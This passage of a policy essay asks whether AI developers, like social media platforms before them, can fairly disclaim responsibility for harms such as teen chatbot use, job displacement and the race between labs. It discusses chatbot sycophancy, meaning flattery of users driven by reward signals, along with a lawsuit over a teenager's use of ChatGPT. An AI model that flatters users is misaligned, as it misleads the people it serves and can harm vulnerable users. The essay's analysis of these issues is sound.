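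Some remedies for social media won't transfer to AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that a two-hour limit or a night block suits AI less well, because teenagers also use chatbots for tutoring and homework. In a Pew survey, 64% of American teenagers said they had used a chatbot, and about 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice. A time limit would restrict schoolwork as well as emotional conversations, while OpenAI's ban on romantic conversations in teenagers' accounts is more targeted.

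Outsiders will probably find AI harder to study than social media. Belli explains that outside researchers can study a feed by collecting what it shows people, at least where profiles are public. But only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, so outside auditors need people to donate their chats.

Even the limited access that social media companies allowed depended on their goodwill. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track public posts. Belli's examples support putting the burden of proof on AI developers, because they may be the only ones who can meet it.

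### Learning from a single precedent

Critics chose social media as the precedent because the blame there turned out to be partly justified. Other industries have faced similar accusations and fared better. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, but the US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2011 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The Court held that games are protected speech and found that the state's studies did not prove that violent games make minors act aggressively. At best, the studies showed a correlation between violent games and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after playing.

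Game makers could easily have made their games less violent, but on that evidence the change would have prevented little or no real violence, so it would not have been a design lever.

With one precedent on each side, nobody can work out how often companies' disclaimers are false. An invented example shows why the disclaimers don't help much. Suppose the public accuses 100 companies of causing harm, and 50 of them could reduce that harm by changing their designs. The 50 that couldn't all say, truthfully, that the harm is society's problem. Of the 50 that could, 45 say the same because admitting the truth would be expensive. So 45 of the 95 companies that disclaim responsibility, or 47%, could reduce the harm. The figure was 50% before any company spoke, so the public learns almost nothing from a disclaimer.

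The platform precedent is evidence of how willing companies are to disclaim responsibility for harms they could reduce, but it doesn't show how many AI developers have that ability. Someone who already thinks developers can do little about job losses therefore has no reason to change her mind because of Facebook, though she does have a reason to ignore the developers' own assurances and look for other evidence.

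A developer could fairly reply that it can't prove a negative, because it can't test every imaginable change to its products. A rule that presumed it guilty until it had done so would punish honest companies along with dishonest ones. It would be more reasonable to ask the developer to test the few changes that outside researchers consider most promising, and to publish the results even when they show no effect. If a similar dispute had arisen over video games, the makers would probably have passed such a test.

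### Four questions to ask about a harm

Some harms are more structural than others, so it makes more sense to judge a company's denial of responsibility separately for each harm than to accept or reject such denials for a whole industry. It helps to ask whether the company can measure its contribution to the harm, what it can change alone, what downsides the change would have, and who has the right to decide.

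A developer can measure how often its chatbot is sycophantic by scoring its answers or by giving users different versions at random. Measuring how the flattery affects users' lives is harder and takes longer. The developer can also change the reward signals on its own, as OpenAI showed when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

AI developers would probably lose some approval and some use. Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team, makes a similar point about protecting children in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google safety chief warns AI could harm children more than social media*. He wants Anthropic and OpenAI to check ages more strictly and Google to let users switch off AI answers in search. He says these steps could reduce use or profits in the short term, but lawsuits and regulation could cost the companies more later. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the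 institute he now runs, which makes his criticism of them more credible.

It is less clear whether AI companies have the right to decide how much their chatbots flatter users. A company may choose its chatbot's tone, and many adults like encouragement. But Belli points out that under the EU's AI Act and California's main AI safety law, the company largely runs its own tests and defines what counts as harmful behavior. European food law, by contrast, defines "safe", and public authorities take samples. Flattery is harder to define than contaminated milk, so a regulator might first specify how to measure it and set a limit later.

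Carozza and Nossel also suggest that companies immediately let users object to an answer and get a reply, and reach a human in cases of severe harm. They found that the published rules for Meta's chatbot ran to just over three pages, compared with about 80 for posts on its social networks. They sit on the Oversight Board that Meta set up, so they may overrate the value of such rules, but the difference in length is large. On sycophancy, the platform precedent applies almost completely, and the developer has even less excuse than a platform because its own model writes the flattery.

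**Job displacement.** A developer can see some of what its customers automate. It can't easily see whether an insurer that bought its software dismissed call handlers, moved them to other work or would have dismissed them anyway. Government employment statistics show more.

A developer may have little power to prevent job losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer replaces 400 call handlers with one developer's software. If the developer had refused to sell, the insurer would have bought a rival's slightly worse product and replaced 380. The refusal would have saved 20 of the 400 jobs and lost the developer the contract. The developer could instead offer a version that drafts replies for staff to check, but an insurer that wants to cut staff probably wouldn't buy it.

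Voters and their governments should decide who bears the losses from automation, because cheaper insurance helps some people while layoffs hurt others. Sanders and Schneier suggest that states could tax AI companies and spend the money on job training and public services. They mention Maryland, which already taxes digital advertising. Unlike one company's restraint, such a tax would apply to every developer that sells in the state, so none would lose customers to a rival that didn't pay it.

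On jobs, then, the developers are mostly right that they can do little alone. But a company that says governments must deal with a problem should not then lobby to stop them. Sanders and Schneier describe how California passed its recent AI laws only after softening the opposition of industry lobbyists. A developer can also give governments the usage data they would need to plan, which would cost it much less than refusing sales.

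**The race between developers.** A laboratory can record how long it tested each model, which tests it dropped and whether a competitor's release was the reason. It knows much less about how its releases affect its competitors' schedules. It can publish these records, admit outside evaluators or pause on its own. The first two are fairly easy. If it pauses, it may lose the market, and Anthropic argues that a pause could even increase the danger.

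Nobody has run an experiment on this, and the platform record offers only a loose parallel. According to Vykhrest, companies had no formal way to share information about terrorist threats until they set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Members share digital fingerprints of terrorist material, so that when one company identifies a video, the others can recognize it. The companies did cooperate, but only after years of Islamic State propaganda on their services. Sharing fingerprints also cost them very little, whereas slowing a training run could cost an AI developer billions.

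Meta's settlement, whose terms tighten if its rivals accept comparable ones, may be a closer model. An AI developer could likewise promise stricter limits that take effect once named competitors accept them. If none joined, the developer would give up little, and the competitors would have to refuse in public.

Only governments can decide how fast the whole industry should go, since no company has a mandate to choose for everyone else. Governments' usual tools may work against each other, though. Schneier on Security calls antitrust law the biggest point of leverage governments have over technology companies, which may be true for privacy or prices. But if antitrust enforcement produced ten leading laboratories instead of three, all ten would have to join any agreement to slow down.

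### The five platform arguments and their AI counterparts

| Platforms' argument | What later emerged | AI counterpart | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users choose what they see | Facebook's own tools produced 64% of joins to extremist groups in a study of German groups | Users misuse chatbots, and adults should be free to use them as they like | Yes for sycophancy, because users can't see the reward signals. Less so for a user who deliberately sets out to do harm |
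| The harm is older than the product and has many causes | Largely true of polarization, but a jury still found the design of Instagram and YouTube a substantial factor in one young woman's distress | Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT | Yes. An earlier cause doesn't show that the product added nothing |
| The evidence is mixed | Experiments did give mixed results, but Facebook held data that it didn't publish | Safety tests are ambiguous, and some harms are hard to measure | Partly. Developers also hold data that outsiders lack, but nobody has data on harms that haven't happened |
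| A private company should not decide what people believe | Facebook could cut the weight of "angry" reactions without judging whether any post was true | Society has to debate what would count as a solution | Yes for changes that need no political judgment. No for sharing the gains from automation, which is for voters to decide |
| One company cannot act alone | Facebook changed its ranking alone in 2018. Meta's limits on teenagers apply even if no rival joins, though they would reach far more teenagers if all did | A laboratory that pauses may simply fall behind less careful ones | Only partly. It applies to chatbot design and to openness about testing, much less to a pause or to refusing to sell software that replaces workers |
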